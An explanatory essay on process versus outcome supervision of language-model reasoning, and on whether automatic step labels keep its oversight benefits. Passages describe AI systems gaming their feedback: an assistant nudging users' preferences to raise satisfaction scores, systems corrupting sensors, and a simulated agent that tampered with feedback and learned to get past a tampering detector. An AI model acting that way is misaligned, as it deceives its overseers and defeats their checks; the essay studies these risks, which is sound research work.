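# Whether automatic step labeling preserves the oversight case for process supervision

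## What is process supervision, and why was it expected to help people oversee AI?

Process supervision is a way of training language models by giving feedback on each step of their reasoning. The alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Both apply to models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers found in the early 2020s that language models solve more problems when they do this.

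Process supervision seemed likely to improve performance, and it also interested people who worry about keeping AI systems under human control. If a person can read and judge each step, then training can reward reasoning that people accept, whereas outcome supervision rewards any reasoning that reaches the correct answer. The hope for better oversight depended on people doing the judging. But human judgments are slow and expensive, and developers have since turned to programs and other language models for most of their step labels. The reasons for expecting better oversight predate that change, and they do not all apply to automatic labels in the same way.

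### A wrong step and a right answer

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two methods on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to work out how many masks he uses every 2 days. One model in the study gave the right answer, 12. It first calculated correctly that he uses 6 masks a day. In its second step, it wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and then multiplied 6 by 2.

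That second step is indefensible as reasoning, yet its arithmetic is exactly what the problem needs. The researchers chose the example because it is so bad, so it doesn't show how often such steps occur. They measure that separately with trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

The model that wrote this solution had learned from outcomes alone, through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its attempts and not others. The model is called the policy, and it produces each step from the problem and the steps so far. In each round of training, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program discarded those with a wrong final answer, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate the rest. The Tyrion solution passes such a filter. The procedure never checks the solution's second step,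 so nothing discourages the policy from writing more steps like it.

Developers can check answers against a key only when one exists. To score other solutions, they train a reward model, a second language model that takes a solution as input and outputs a number for its quality. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on labels for final results, while a process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for steps and outputs a score after each one. Developers then combine the step scores into a single score for the solution, usually by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Either way, one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score, so a PRM that gave the nonsense about Tyrion a low score would rank that solution low despite its correct answer.

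Developers use reward models in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, and training shifts the policy toward whatever scores high. In best-of-N, the policy doesn't change. It writes N solutions, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The difference matters for oversight because reinforcement learning also adapts the policy to the reward model's mistakes. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's large study of human step labels, used only best-of-N.

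### Three ways to label a step

The steps a process reward model (PRM) rewards depend on its labels. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists three mainstream sources of these labels: human annotators, estimates from sampled solutions, and language models used as judges.

Before step labeling was automated, people did it. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, if any. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the correct solution could no longer be reached without undoing it. The Tyrion step meets the first criterion, because a day does not contain two days, but not the second, because it ends with 12 masks every 2 days and the right answer is one line away. Either criterion is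 enough, so an annotator who follows the instructions marks the step wrong.

OpenAI's labelers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. According to the instructions that Lightman and colleagues describe, a step was neutral if it was appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contained only computations that are easy to verify. A step that also made progress toward the solution was positive. All other steps were negative, including the Tyrion step, however much progress it makes.

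Lightman and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that there was no simple way to automate step labeling. That December, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed a way in *Math-Shepherd*. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they give a language model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer continues to a final answer several times (eight in their experiments), and a program compares each answer with the known one. Each continuation is called a rollout, and the resulting mark for the step is a rollout label. In one version, the step counts as good if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer. In another, its score is the share of rollouts that do, which estimates the step's value, meaning the probability that this completer gets from that step to the correct answer.

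In the Tyrion example, the completer continues from a text that already contains the figure 12, and a program checks whether the continuations end in 12. Presumably nearly all of them would, and the step would get the best label available, although no part of the method checks whether there are two days in a day. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition introduces some noise, as outcome labels do, but report that it still trains good reward models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the estimate as free of human annotation at each step but still "anchored to the final target".

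A judge label comes from a language model that reads a step and judges it. In most such systems, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, developers prompt the model for an explicit verdict, and a program converts the text into a label or score. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate each step as good, neutral or bad. Good steps are logical, relevant and, above all, correct. Neutral steps are relevant but have minor flaws or gaps, and bad steps are wrong or show a misunderstanding.

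A strict judge would rate the Tyrion step bad, but a lenient one could rate it neutral, since 6 times 2 is the right calculation and "2 days in a day" may just be clumsy wording. The rating depends on how developers trained and prompted the judge, and no person has to look at the step.

Researchers moved away from human labeling mostly because of its cost. Uesato and colleagues screened 91 candidate annotators, accepted 21, and had 1,560 labeled solutions after removing unreliable work. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, with about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions, took two phases of collection and continuous quality checks. Wang and colleagues labeled around 440,000 solutions without human annotators. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes the growing interest in automated labeling to the labor and expense of human annotation. Even Lightman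 and colleagues used a large PRM trained on human labels to label steps for smaller models, because they could not afford the comparisons otherwise.

Rollouts take computing time, which later methods reduce. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes one such method, OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first wrong step in a solution, so the completer does not have to run from every step.

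### Four claims about oversight

The DeepMind and OpenAI studies and an earlier essay, *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), argue that process supervision would help people oversee AI. The essay is by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit. Together these texts make four distinct claims, though none of them presents the claims as a numbered list.

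Endorsement is the claim that process supervision rewards steps that people judge to be right. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for aligned behavior. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes training the model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans" as an important alignment benefit. The Tyrion example shows this benefit, since a filter on final answers rewards a nonsensical step that a conscientious annotator would not endorse.

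OpenAI's own study did not test that claim, however. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models but left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so they could show that a PRM picks better solutions but not that a policy trained on its scores reasons in ways people endorse. Labelers also judged only a sample of steps, and the PRM generalizes from that sample to steps that nobody has read. Even with human labels, then, the policy is trained on the PRM's predictions of what people would endorse, and the claim holds only as far as the PRM generalizes correctly.

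The second claim, outcome independence, is that the reward for a step does not depend on what happens afterwards, so a system gains nothing by gaming the result. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that nobody can fully specify a long-term objective such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers therefore use measurable proxies, which do not fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. As systems improve, they put more and more of their effort into scoring well on the proxy. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that systems will eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that is the easier way to get a high score.

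Uesato and colleagues make the same argument about tampering, which means corrupting the mechanism that supplies the feedback. They imagine an assistant that developers optimize for total user satisfaction. It may nudge users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, because reported satisfaction then goes up. If users instead rated each action on its own, the assistant could still change their preferences, but the change would come too late to affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training would not favor that action. Uesato and colleagues object to keeping outcome measures and penalizing tampering whenever someone notices it, because this works only for tampering people can detect, and a gradual shift in users' preferences is hard to detect.

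For a formal version, they refer to two papers. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) states the general problem of how to design an agent that pursues a given objective when it can influence every form of feedback that describes the objective. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) offers a solution that combines approval and decoupling. With approval, a supervisor scores an action for its overall desirability, including long-term effects, and the agent prefers the action with the highest score, with no credit for later rewards. With decoupling, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each moment, carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the reply.

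If the agent takes an action that corrupts the feedback channel, the corruption affects the score of whichever action the agent was asking about. The agent drew the action it took and the action it asked about independently, so tampering gets no special benefit. If the corruption adds the same amount to every score, it drops out of the average update, and the agent learns as it would have from uncorrupted feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and receives feedback through the distance between two blocks, which it can push. A standard agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes. Agents that learned from approval of the actions they took tampered in 18 or 26 percent, depending on the algorithm, and decoupling the two actions reduced these figures to 6 and 12 percent. An agent trained on secure rewards, which had no reason to tamper,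 disturbed the blocks in 6 percent. When the researchers penalized a standard agent for detected tampering, it learned to get past the detector and tampered in 84 percent of episodes.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The authors doubt that real-world corruption would add the same amount to every score. The results also depend on an accurate supervisor, which in the experiment was a neural network already trained on the true rewards. Human supervisors have no such training. But the setup clarifies what outcome independence requires. A supervisor can consider where an action will lead, as long as the reward does not depend on what actually happens next. Stuhlmüller and Byun make the same distinction with the example of an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, judged by their returns, while a process-based one learns to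 make decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. For Tyrion's masks, the corresponding test is whether the second step gets the same mark even when the model goes on to get the final line wrong and answer 13.

The third claim, legibility, is that process supervision selects for reasoning that people can follow and check. Uesato and colleagues argue that annotators can only approve of steps they understand, so a policy that learns from their approval will tend toward understandable steps. Optimizing for outcomes may instead produce strategies that are hard to understand, if those are the easiest way to a good result. They note that the steps in the Tyrion solution did not need to make sense to a human reader, or even be correct English, because training rewarded only the final answer. They hope that, in the longer term, understandable reasoning will help people notice when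 a system uses deceptive or unethical means to reach an attractive result.

OpenAI's labeling rules reward steps for being easy to verify as well as correct. Read literally, the rules make a correct step negative if it contains a computation that is not easy to verify, because the step meets the definition of neither positive nor neutral.

Process supervision requires somebody who understands the task. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout, where an outcome-based method can optimize for power consumption and area, but a process-based method needs people who know in detail how to design chips. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the neural network's activations. Legible steps make the text easier to check, but they don't guarantee that it faithfully records how the model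 got its answer.

The last claim, reach, is that people can supervise the steps of a task even when nobody can check its result. Stuhlmüller and Byun consider this the most important claim in the near term. Outcome data for forecasts over several decades or decisions on AI policy are expensive or impossible to collect, while data on what keeps people watching videos arrive constantly. They therefore expect systems trained on outcomes to get good at keeping people watching before they get good at long-term forecasting or policy. They propose breaking a long task into short pieces that make sense by themselves, and giving demonstrations and feedback on the pieces. To decide whether to take iron supplements, for example, one can search for studies, check whether each is a randomized trial with participants similar to the person asking, discard those that fail, and summarize the rest. A supervisor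 can judge each step without waiting to see how the supplements affect anyone.

Lightman and colleagues also expect easily checked answers to become rare in more complex fields. They note that without such an answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake, which is what their labelers did. Using process supervision in those fields therefore depends on someone being able to label steps without knowing the result. An attentive reader can object to "2 days in a day" without an answer key, but a rollout label for the same step requires the correct answer, 12. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* makes this dependence on known answers its main criticism of rollouts. However, DeepMind's annotators had a reference solution and OpenAI's labelers had the final answer, so neither study shows how well people label steps when nobody knows the result.

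### The negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues also make an argument about adoption. Safer methods sometimes make a system perform worse, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Developers are under pressure to release the most capable model they can, so any such loss gives them a reason to skip the safer method. In the OpenAI experiments, the PRM chose correct solutions more often than the ORM did, so the method with the alignment advantages also performed better. They call this a negative alignment tax and hope it will lead more developers to adopt process supervision, with good side effects for alignment. In its announcement, OpenAI limits the finding to "at least in the math domain" and says that nobody yet knows how far it extends.

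The argument addressed a worry that Stuhlmüller and Byun had acknowledged a year earlier. They conceded that optimizing a whole system for any single metric almost always gives better results on that metric, and that the system's parts then soon lose their separate meaning. A reader of the version that Ought posted on the Alignment Forum added that whoever maintains a process-based system will face strong pressure to optimize it end to end. A method that is safer and also scores better on the metric would relieve that pressure.

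But the argument holds only to the extent that the method that performs well is also the safe one. Developers adopt whatever raises the score at an acceptable cost. If a cheaper kind of step label raises it as much as human labels do, they will choose that kind, and the negative tax will speed the spread of a method whose safety advantages nobody has established. The comparison also leaves out the labelers' wages, which are a tax on using human labels.

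### Keeping one claim and losing another

Some of the four claims can hold when others fail. Suppose a firm's managers rate each of an AI adviser's recommendations a year later, once profits are known. The managers endorse what they reward and may fully understand it, but the reward now depends on results, so an adviser that could manipulate the accounts would gain by doing so. Conversely, a judge model that never sees an answer key can produce labels that are independent of the outcome and extend to problems with no key, even if no person has endorsed any step.

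Rollout labels require the correct answer, so they can't extend supervision to problems where the answer is unknown. In mathematics, they may still match human judgment much of the time, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues expect process-based and outcome-based feedback to agree more closely in math than in other fields. Elsewhere, bad behavior can help produce a highly rated result, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. A labeling method's close match with human judgment on math problems is therefore weak evidence that it would still favor the steps people endorse where oversight matters most.

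Labeling every step doesn't necessarily make supervision process-based either. Uesato and colleagues note that a person rating intermediate steps could be evaluating the steps themselves or deferring to an evaluation of their results. An annotator who knows the reference answer is 12 can easily approve a step that ends in 12 without checking the reasoning. OpenAI gave its labelers the final answers to help them clear up their own misunderstandings, but this also made it possible for them to judge steps by their results.

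The ORM in the DeepMind study is the limiting case. Uesato and colleagues trained it with a label after each step, as they did the PRM, but each label recorded only whether the final answer was right. Both steps of the Tyrion solution would therefore be labeled correct, including the one with "2 days in a day".

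## What did the experiments with human step labels show?

Automatic labels can only preserve what human labels achieved. The evidence for what human labels achieved comes mainly from DeepMind's 2022 study and OpenAI's 2023 study, both of which used models now several generations old. DeepMind's researchers trained policies on different kinds of feedback and had people check the steps those policies wrote. OpenAI's researchers collected far more labels but never trained a policy on them.

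### Wrong steps behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To measure trace error, they took 200 problems that a trained system had answered correctly and had two people check each solution for wrong steps. They left out wrong answers because a program can filter those out, but someone has to read a solution to find a bad step behind a right answer.

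Some policies started as the base model with five worked examples in its prompt. The others started as a version of the model fine-tuned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. This fine-tuning is already a kind of process supervision, because the model learns from every step a person wrote.

Reinforcement learning then used one of three rewards. With the final-answer reward, the policy learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. With the ORM, it generated 96 solutions to each problem and learned from the one with the highest score. With the PRM, it generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions and a reward model chose among them. The policy trained with the PRM used the PRM for this, and the other systems discussed below used an ORM.

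| Start | Reward in training | Trace error (range between raters) | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answer | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Five examples | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human-written solutions | None | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answer | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
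| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it. They compare a policy trained on final answers, which had a trace error of 12.4 percent, with one trained on the PRM, which had 3.8 percent. But the two policies also had different starting points, and much of the gap seems to come from that difference. Among the policies that first learned from human-written solutions, the final-answer reward did about as well as the other two rewards. The study did not train a policy on the PRM from the five-example start, which would have helped to separate the two influences.

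The fine-tuned policy's trace error also depended on how the final answer was chosen from 96 solutions. It was 11.4 percent with a majority vote, which used no reward model, and 4.4 percent when the ORM chose.

The ranges in the table are wide. The low end of each range is the share of solutions in which both raters found a wrong step, and the high end is the share in which at least one did. For the policy with the lowest trace error, the low end is zero, so the two raters never found a wrong step in the same solution. With 200 solutions per system, the difference between 3.4 and 3.8 percent is less than one solution.

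The raters agreed on 87 percent of solutions, but most solutions had no mistake, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.34, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators had agreed far better when they labeled the training data, with a kappa of about 0.9 for locating the first mistake. That data came from problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear mistake, while a wrong step in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle. This is a problem for the endorsement claim, because human labels are supposed to catch exactly the wrong steps that occur in solutions with right answers.

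Five randomly chosen solutions that raters faulted illustrate the difficulty of labeling steps. In one, a boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet Julia rows, and she has to row 80 feet. The model calculates 1.6 liters but then gives the correct final answer, 16. In another, a rater objected to a blank line in a solution that the researchers considered correct.

### Why the outcome reward model did so well

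The ORM was trained on outcome labels, without human step labels, yet the policy trained on it made as few trace errors as the one trained on the PRM. To find out why, Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with both kinds of labels for the same 913 steps. The predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77 percent of the time.

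The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally and checking the solution against it. They also point to the drop in trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 percent. Trace error counts only solutions with right answers, so a model that checked only the answer could not have produced that drop.

Part of the 85 percent may come from the ORM only estimating the odds of success. Suppose a solution has five steps and goes wrong in the fourth. A person marks the first three steps correct, but the outcome label for all five is "incorrect". The ORM makes each prediction from the steps so far, and the first three may contain no sign of the later mistake. A well-trained ORM will then often predict "correct" for them, which agrees with the person and disagrees with the outcome label.

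A second comparison addresses this objection by using only the last step, where there are no later steps to predict. The two kinds of label differ there only when a right answer follows from faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM still agreed more with the human labels. This is better evidence that the ORM had learned something about reasoning, but the validation set had only 162 solutions, and only those with a right answer and a wrong step help distinguish between the two explanations.

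The researchers warn against generalizing from the result because it may depend on how hard it is for the model to compute the answer with and without the written steps, and on how seldom wrong steps in math lead to right answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) offers some support for the second condition. Its experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. When models instead had to choose the better of two responses, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique. With only two options, a model can easily be right for a bad reason. Later experiments have tested more directly what outcome-trained reward models detect.

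The similar results for the ORM and PRM are also weak evidence of what a larger number of human labels could do. The 1,560 annotated solutions contained 9,856 step labels, too few to train a PRM from scratch, so the researchers used them to adjust the finished ORM. They had trained the ORM on 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or roughly 680,000 in total. In effect, the study compared an outcome model with the same model after a small adjustment using human labels.

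The correction may still have helped. Uesato and colleagues also tried an early automatic method, which labels steps by matching the results of intermediate calculations. With that method, 15.9 percent of final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1 percent when the PRM chose among the fine-tuned policy's solutions.

### OpenAI's larger test

Lightman and colleagues used GPT-4, about 800,000 human step labels and the harder problems of MATH. The policy wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution with the highest PRM score had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. The ORM was only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition math, the PRM's top-scoring solution had the right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent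 for the ORM's.

DeepMind had found little difference in final answers between process and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their results to scale. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better than outcome supervision as the data grew. They believe it works better because step labels show where a solution went wrong, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the outcome.

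All of these results measure only whether the final answer was correct. If the PRM had chosen a solution that contained "2 days in a day" but ended with the right number, the researchers would have counted it as a success. They did not report trace error, so the results don't show how many of the chosen solutions contained a wrong step.

The researchers also did not use the PRM to train any policy. They call reinforcement learning a natural next step and say they left it out intentionally. The only MATH solutions the policy trained on were selected by outcome. To teach it to write one step per line, the researchers sampled solutions, kept those with the right answer, and fine-tuned it on them.

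The omission matters because the PRM made mistakes. In one published example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Each bag started with one ball of each of five colors, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways for this to happen, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the right color to choose from each time. The PRM missed the error. In best-of-N, a mistake like this affects one problem, but a policy rewarded by the PRM could learn to repeat it.

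Even the large ORM and the large PRM differed in more than the kind of supervision. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, while the PRM was trained on a much smaller set that the researchers had selected for difficulty. For a fair comparison, they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. The large PRM supplied step labels, marking a step wrong if it gave a negative label more than a 20 percent probability, and outcome labels, marking a solution correct only if every step passed. The third kind came from checking the final answer.

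Step labels worked best at every amount of data. The large PRM's outcome labels came second. The researchers suggest that these labels beat answer checking because the PRM can reject a correct answer reached through bad reasoning.

No person labeled anything in this experiment, although the large PRM that supplied the step labels had learned from human labels. The cleanest evidence that step labels outperform outcome labels therefore comes from machine-generated labels, and the performance gain behind the negative alignment tax does not require a person to judge each step.

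### What the labelers knew

Labelers in both studies knew the right answer, so they could judge steps by whether the solution reached it. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labelers toward one way of solving a problem. They wanted labels for their current PRM's mistakes, so they mostly showed labelers solutions that the PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The share of solutions that ended correctly was 85.1 percent in the first phase and only 13.2 percent in the second, which produced about 95 percent of the labels. After a few dozen second-phase solutions, a labeler could reasonably expect a mistake in the next one.

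This selection made good use of the labelers' time, but it left the PRM with few examples of the case that first motivated human labels, in which a solution reaches the right answer despite a bad step. Only solutions with correct final answers can include this case, and they made up 14.2 percent of the whole dataset. For most of the others, checking the final answer would also have shown that there was an error, though not where it was.

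Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave as their second criterion for a major mistake that nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing the step. This criterion concerns where a step leads. An annotator can apply it without knowing what the policy did next, so it is compatible with outcome independence, but it is close to what a rollout label estimates by sampling.

Neither study had people label the same steps with and without the answer, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may do little harm in math, because the policy's output can't change the correct answer. It could matter more elsewhere, as with the AI adviser whose recommendations managers rate once they know the profits.

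The labels reflect the researchers' standards as well as the labelers'. OpenAI admitted only labelers who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions. DeepMind required candidates to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three authors agreed. Some screening is necessary, since many people can't check a proof or even a long word problem. But "endorsed by humans" here means endorsed by people selected for agreeing with the researchers.

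### People reading the solutions since 2025

Few newer studies have had people check the reasoning of trained policies. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students with competition experience read olympiad solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The models answered 117 of 146 problems correctly, but the students found sound reasoning in 49.6 percent of those solutions. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning behind it.

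In DeepMind's terms, that is a trace error of about 50 percent. The comparison is loose, because these problems are much harder and the students graded strictly, failing any solution that guessed a general rule from a few cases. Still, the result weakens the idea that right answers in math nearly always come from right steps. Guo and colleagues did not include a policy trained on process rewards, so we can't tell whether such rewards would have helped.

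*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. A miracle step is a sudden jump to a correct result without a valid derivation, like the jump from 1.6 to 16 liters in Julia's boat. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, one on final answers and one on scores from a reward model. The reward model reads the whole solution and scores it using a guide that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. Like human step labels, this reward concerns the reasoning, but it comes from models and applies to whole solutions instead of individual steps.

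Mang and colleagues report that the second reward cut miracle steps by 71 percent, from 175 to 50. But Gemini did the counting, and the count excludes solutions that Gemini had given a perfect score under its own guide. This kind of reward is least able to discourage bad solutions that receive perfect scores.

To check Gemini's reliability, the researchers also had people judge some of the solutions. According to their table of agreement, people found unsound reasoning in 152 of 403 solutions (38 percent) from the policy trained on final answers and in 153 of 457 (33 percent) from the other policy. The difference could be due to chance. The two sets of problems also differed, so the comparison could understate the benefit if the second policy solved harder problems. The human judgments don't confirm an improvement as large as the one in Gemini's judgments.

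The results also depended heavily on the choice of judge. Gemini faulted 93 solutions that people accepted, and accepted only 9 that people faulted. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports hardly any right answers with invalid reasoning on problems from MATH, but Mang and colleagues' annotators found 44 such solutions among 316 for MATH problems. The two experiments used different policies and gave Gemini different instructions, so neither figure settles how common such solutions are.

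In a newer experiment without human raters, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), a very small model was trained on GSM8K with rewards for steps whose calculations matched those in a reference solution. Its accuracy was 63.7 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for training on final answers. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 22 percent of the step-rewarded solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 percent for the model trained on final answers, although the abstract states the opposite. The sample is tiny, but a model can plausibly earn rewards for correct calculations while the argument connecting them gets worse.

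### Which claims the experiments tested

Of the four claims, the experiments came close to testing only endorsement. Uesato and colleagues trained a policy on a PRM and had people read its solutions, and the readers accepted most of the steps. They also accepted most of the steps from policies trained on an ORM or, starting from a good initial policy, on final answers alone. The experiment therefore shows that training on human step labels is compatible with low trace error, but not that the labels are necessary.

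The experiments did not test the argued benefits of outcome independence. A policy that solves grade-school word problems has no user to manipulate and no sensor to corrupt, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset's limited scope prevents the study of some safety problems. They list avoiding tampering among the motivations for process-based feedback that nobody had yet validated with experiments.

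The same list includes legibility. Trace error is related, since a rater can't easily approve a step that makes no sense, but it counts wrong steps rather than steps that are hard to follow. OpenAI's labeling rules mentioned ease of verification, but Lightman and colleagues did not measure whether people could check the chosen solutions more quickly or accurately than others.

Neither study tested reach, because the labelers always had a known answer. The nearest evidence that Uesato and colleagues cite is a 2021 project in which Wu and colleagues trained models to summarize whole books. Paying people to judge summaries of entire books would have cost too much, so people judged summaries of short passages, and the model combined these into longer ones. This shows that people can supervise the parts of a task whose final result is too expensive to check, but not that they can correctly label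 the steps of a hard argument when nobody knows the right conclusion.

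## Is a rollout label an outcome reward in another form?

A rollout label depends on whether a completer reaches the known answer from a step, and nobody judges the step itself. How close this comes to outcome supervision depends on how developers turn the labels into rewards. If they reward the policy for each change in value between steps, its total reward equals the outcome reward minus a constant. If they reward it for the values themselves, the total may not track either the outcome or the soundness of the steps.

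### What the labels measure

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues judge a step by "its potential to deduce the correct answer", because they take the purpose of reasoning to be reaching a well-founded outcome. Their hard label is 1 if at least one of N continuations ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise, while their soft label is the fraction that do. Neither label measures whether the outcome is well founded.

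The soft label estimates the completer's chance of success, so a step affects the label only as part of the text the completer continues from. Two steps that leave the completer equally likely to succeed get the same soft label on average, even if one is a valid deduction and the other is a false statement such as "there are 2 days in a day".

The value also depends on the completer, so the label is partly a measurement of the completer. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and compared their labels with those from several completers. Labels from larger completers were closer to the human labels. The match became markedly worse when they removed the questions used in this comparison from the completer's training data, and they infer that a completer works better if it has seen the questions in advance.

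More rollouts make the estimate more precise, but they don't change what it estimates. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with six rollouts per step and add more, up to 32, where the success rate is still uncertain. They call the result an "empirical success probability" and train their PRM to predict it.

Hard labels add their own distortion. Suppose a step contains a mistake, and the completer recovers from it in 20 percent of its continuations. With eight rollouts, the probability that all fail is 0.8⁸, or 0.17, so the step is labeled good with probability 0.83. Suppose another step is sound but leads into a difficult calculation, which the completer gets right only 5 percent of the time. Its probability of being labeled good is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 0.34, less than half that of the flawed step.

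Soft labels don't correct this, since they average 0.20 for the flawed step and 0.05 for the sound one. More rollouts don't help either. With 64, the hard label would be "good" almost every time for the flawed step and 96 percent of the time for the sound one, making the two nearly indistinguishable.

Wang and colleagues saw signs of this effect. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts, the hard labels agreed with the researchers' own labels for 86 percent of the steps. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to false positives. They still trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience, and found that soft labels produced a reward model of similar quality.

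The probabilities 0.83 and 0.34 are also the success rates of a stronger completer, one that makes eight attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. A hard label therefore also measures a value on average, so the mathematics of values applies to both formulas.

### Paying for changes in value

The advantage of a step is the change in value it brings about. Let V₀ be the completer's chance of success from the problem alone, V₁ its chance after the first step, and so on up to Vₙ after the last. The solution is then complete, so Vₙ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If developers pay each step its advantage, the payments add up to

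(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀.

Each value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. This leaves the outcome, Vₙ, minus the first value, which was fixed before the policy wrote anything.

Suppose the values are 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 1. The step rewards are then 0.4, −0.6 and 0.7, which sum to 0.5. The total for any solution to this problem is 0.5 if the final answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong, so the total ranks solutions exactly as a check of the final answer would.

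The policy loses 0.6 in reward for the bad step but regains it with the next one, because a solution that ends correctly must recover whatever value it lost. By contrast, if a human annotator marks a step as wrong, the mark stays negative even if the solution later recovers.

In the problem about Tyrion's masks, unsound reasoning may not receive even a temporary penalty. Suppose the completer solves the problem 80 percent of the time from the start and 90 percent of the time after the correct first step. The second step contains the figure 12, which raises the completer's chance to about 100 percent whether the step says "there are 2 days in a day" or correctly multiplies 6 masks a day by 2 days. Both versions earn 0.1, so the rewards for sound and unsound reasoning here match at every step as well as in total.

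Reinforcement learning researchers had studied rewards of this kind long before they used them to train language models. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way to help an agent learn a task whose main reward comes late. It can easily go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for making progress toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

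Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that avoids such failures. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and the added reward for each step is the new state's potential minus the old state's. Riding in a loop earns no added reward, because the agent ends where it started. They proved that adding these rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, may make a different policy optimal.

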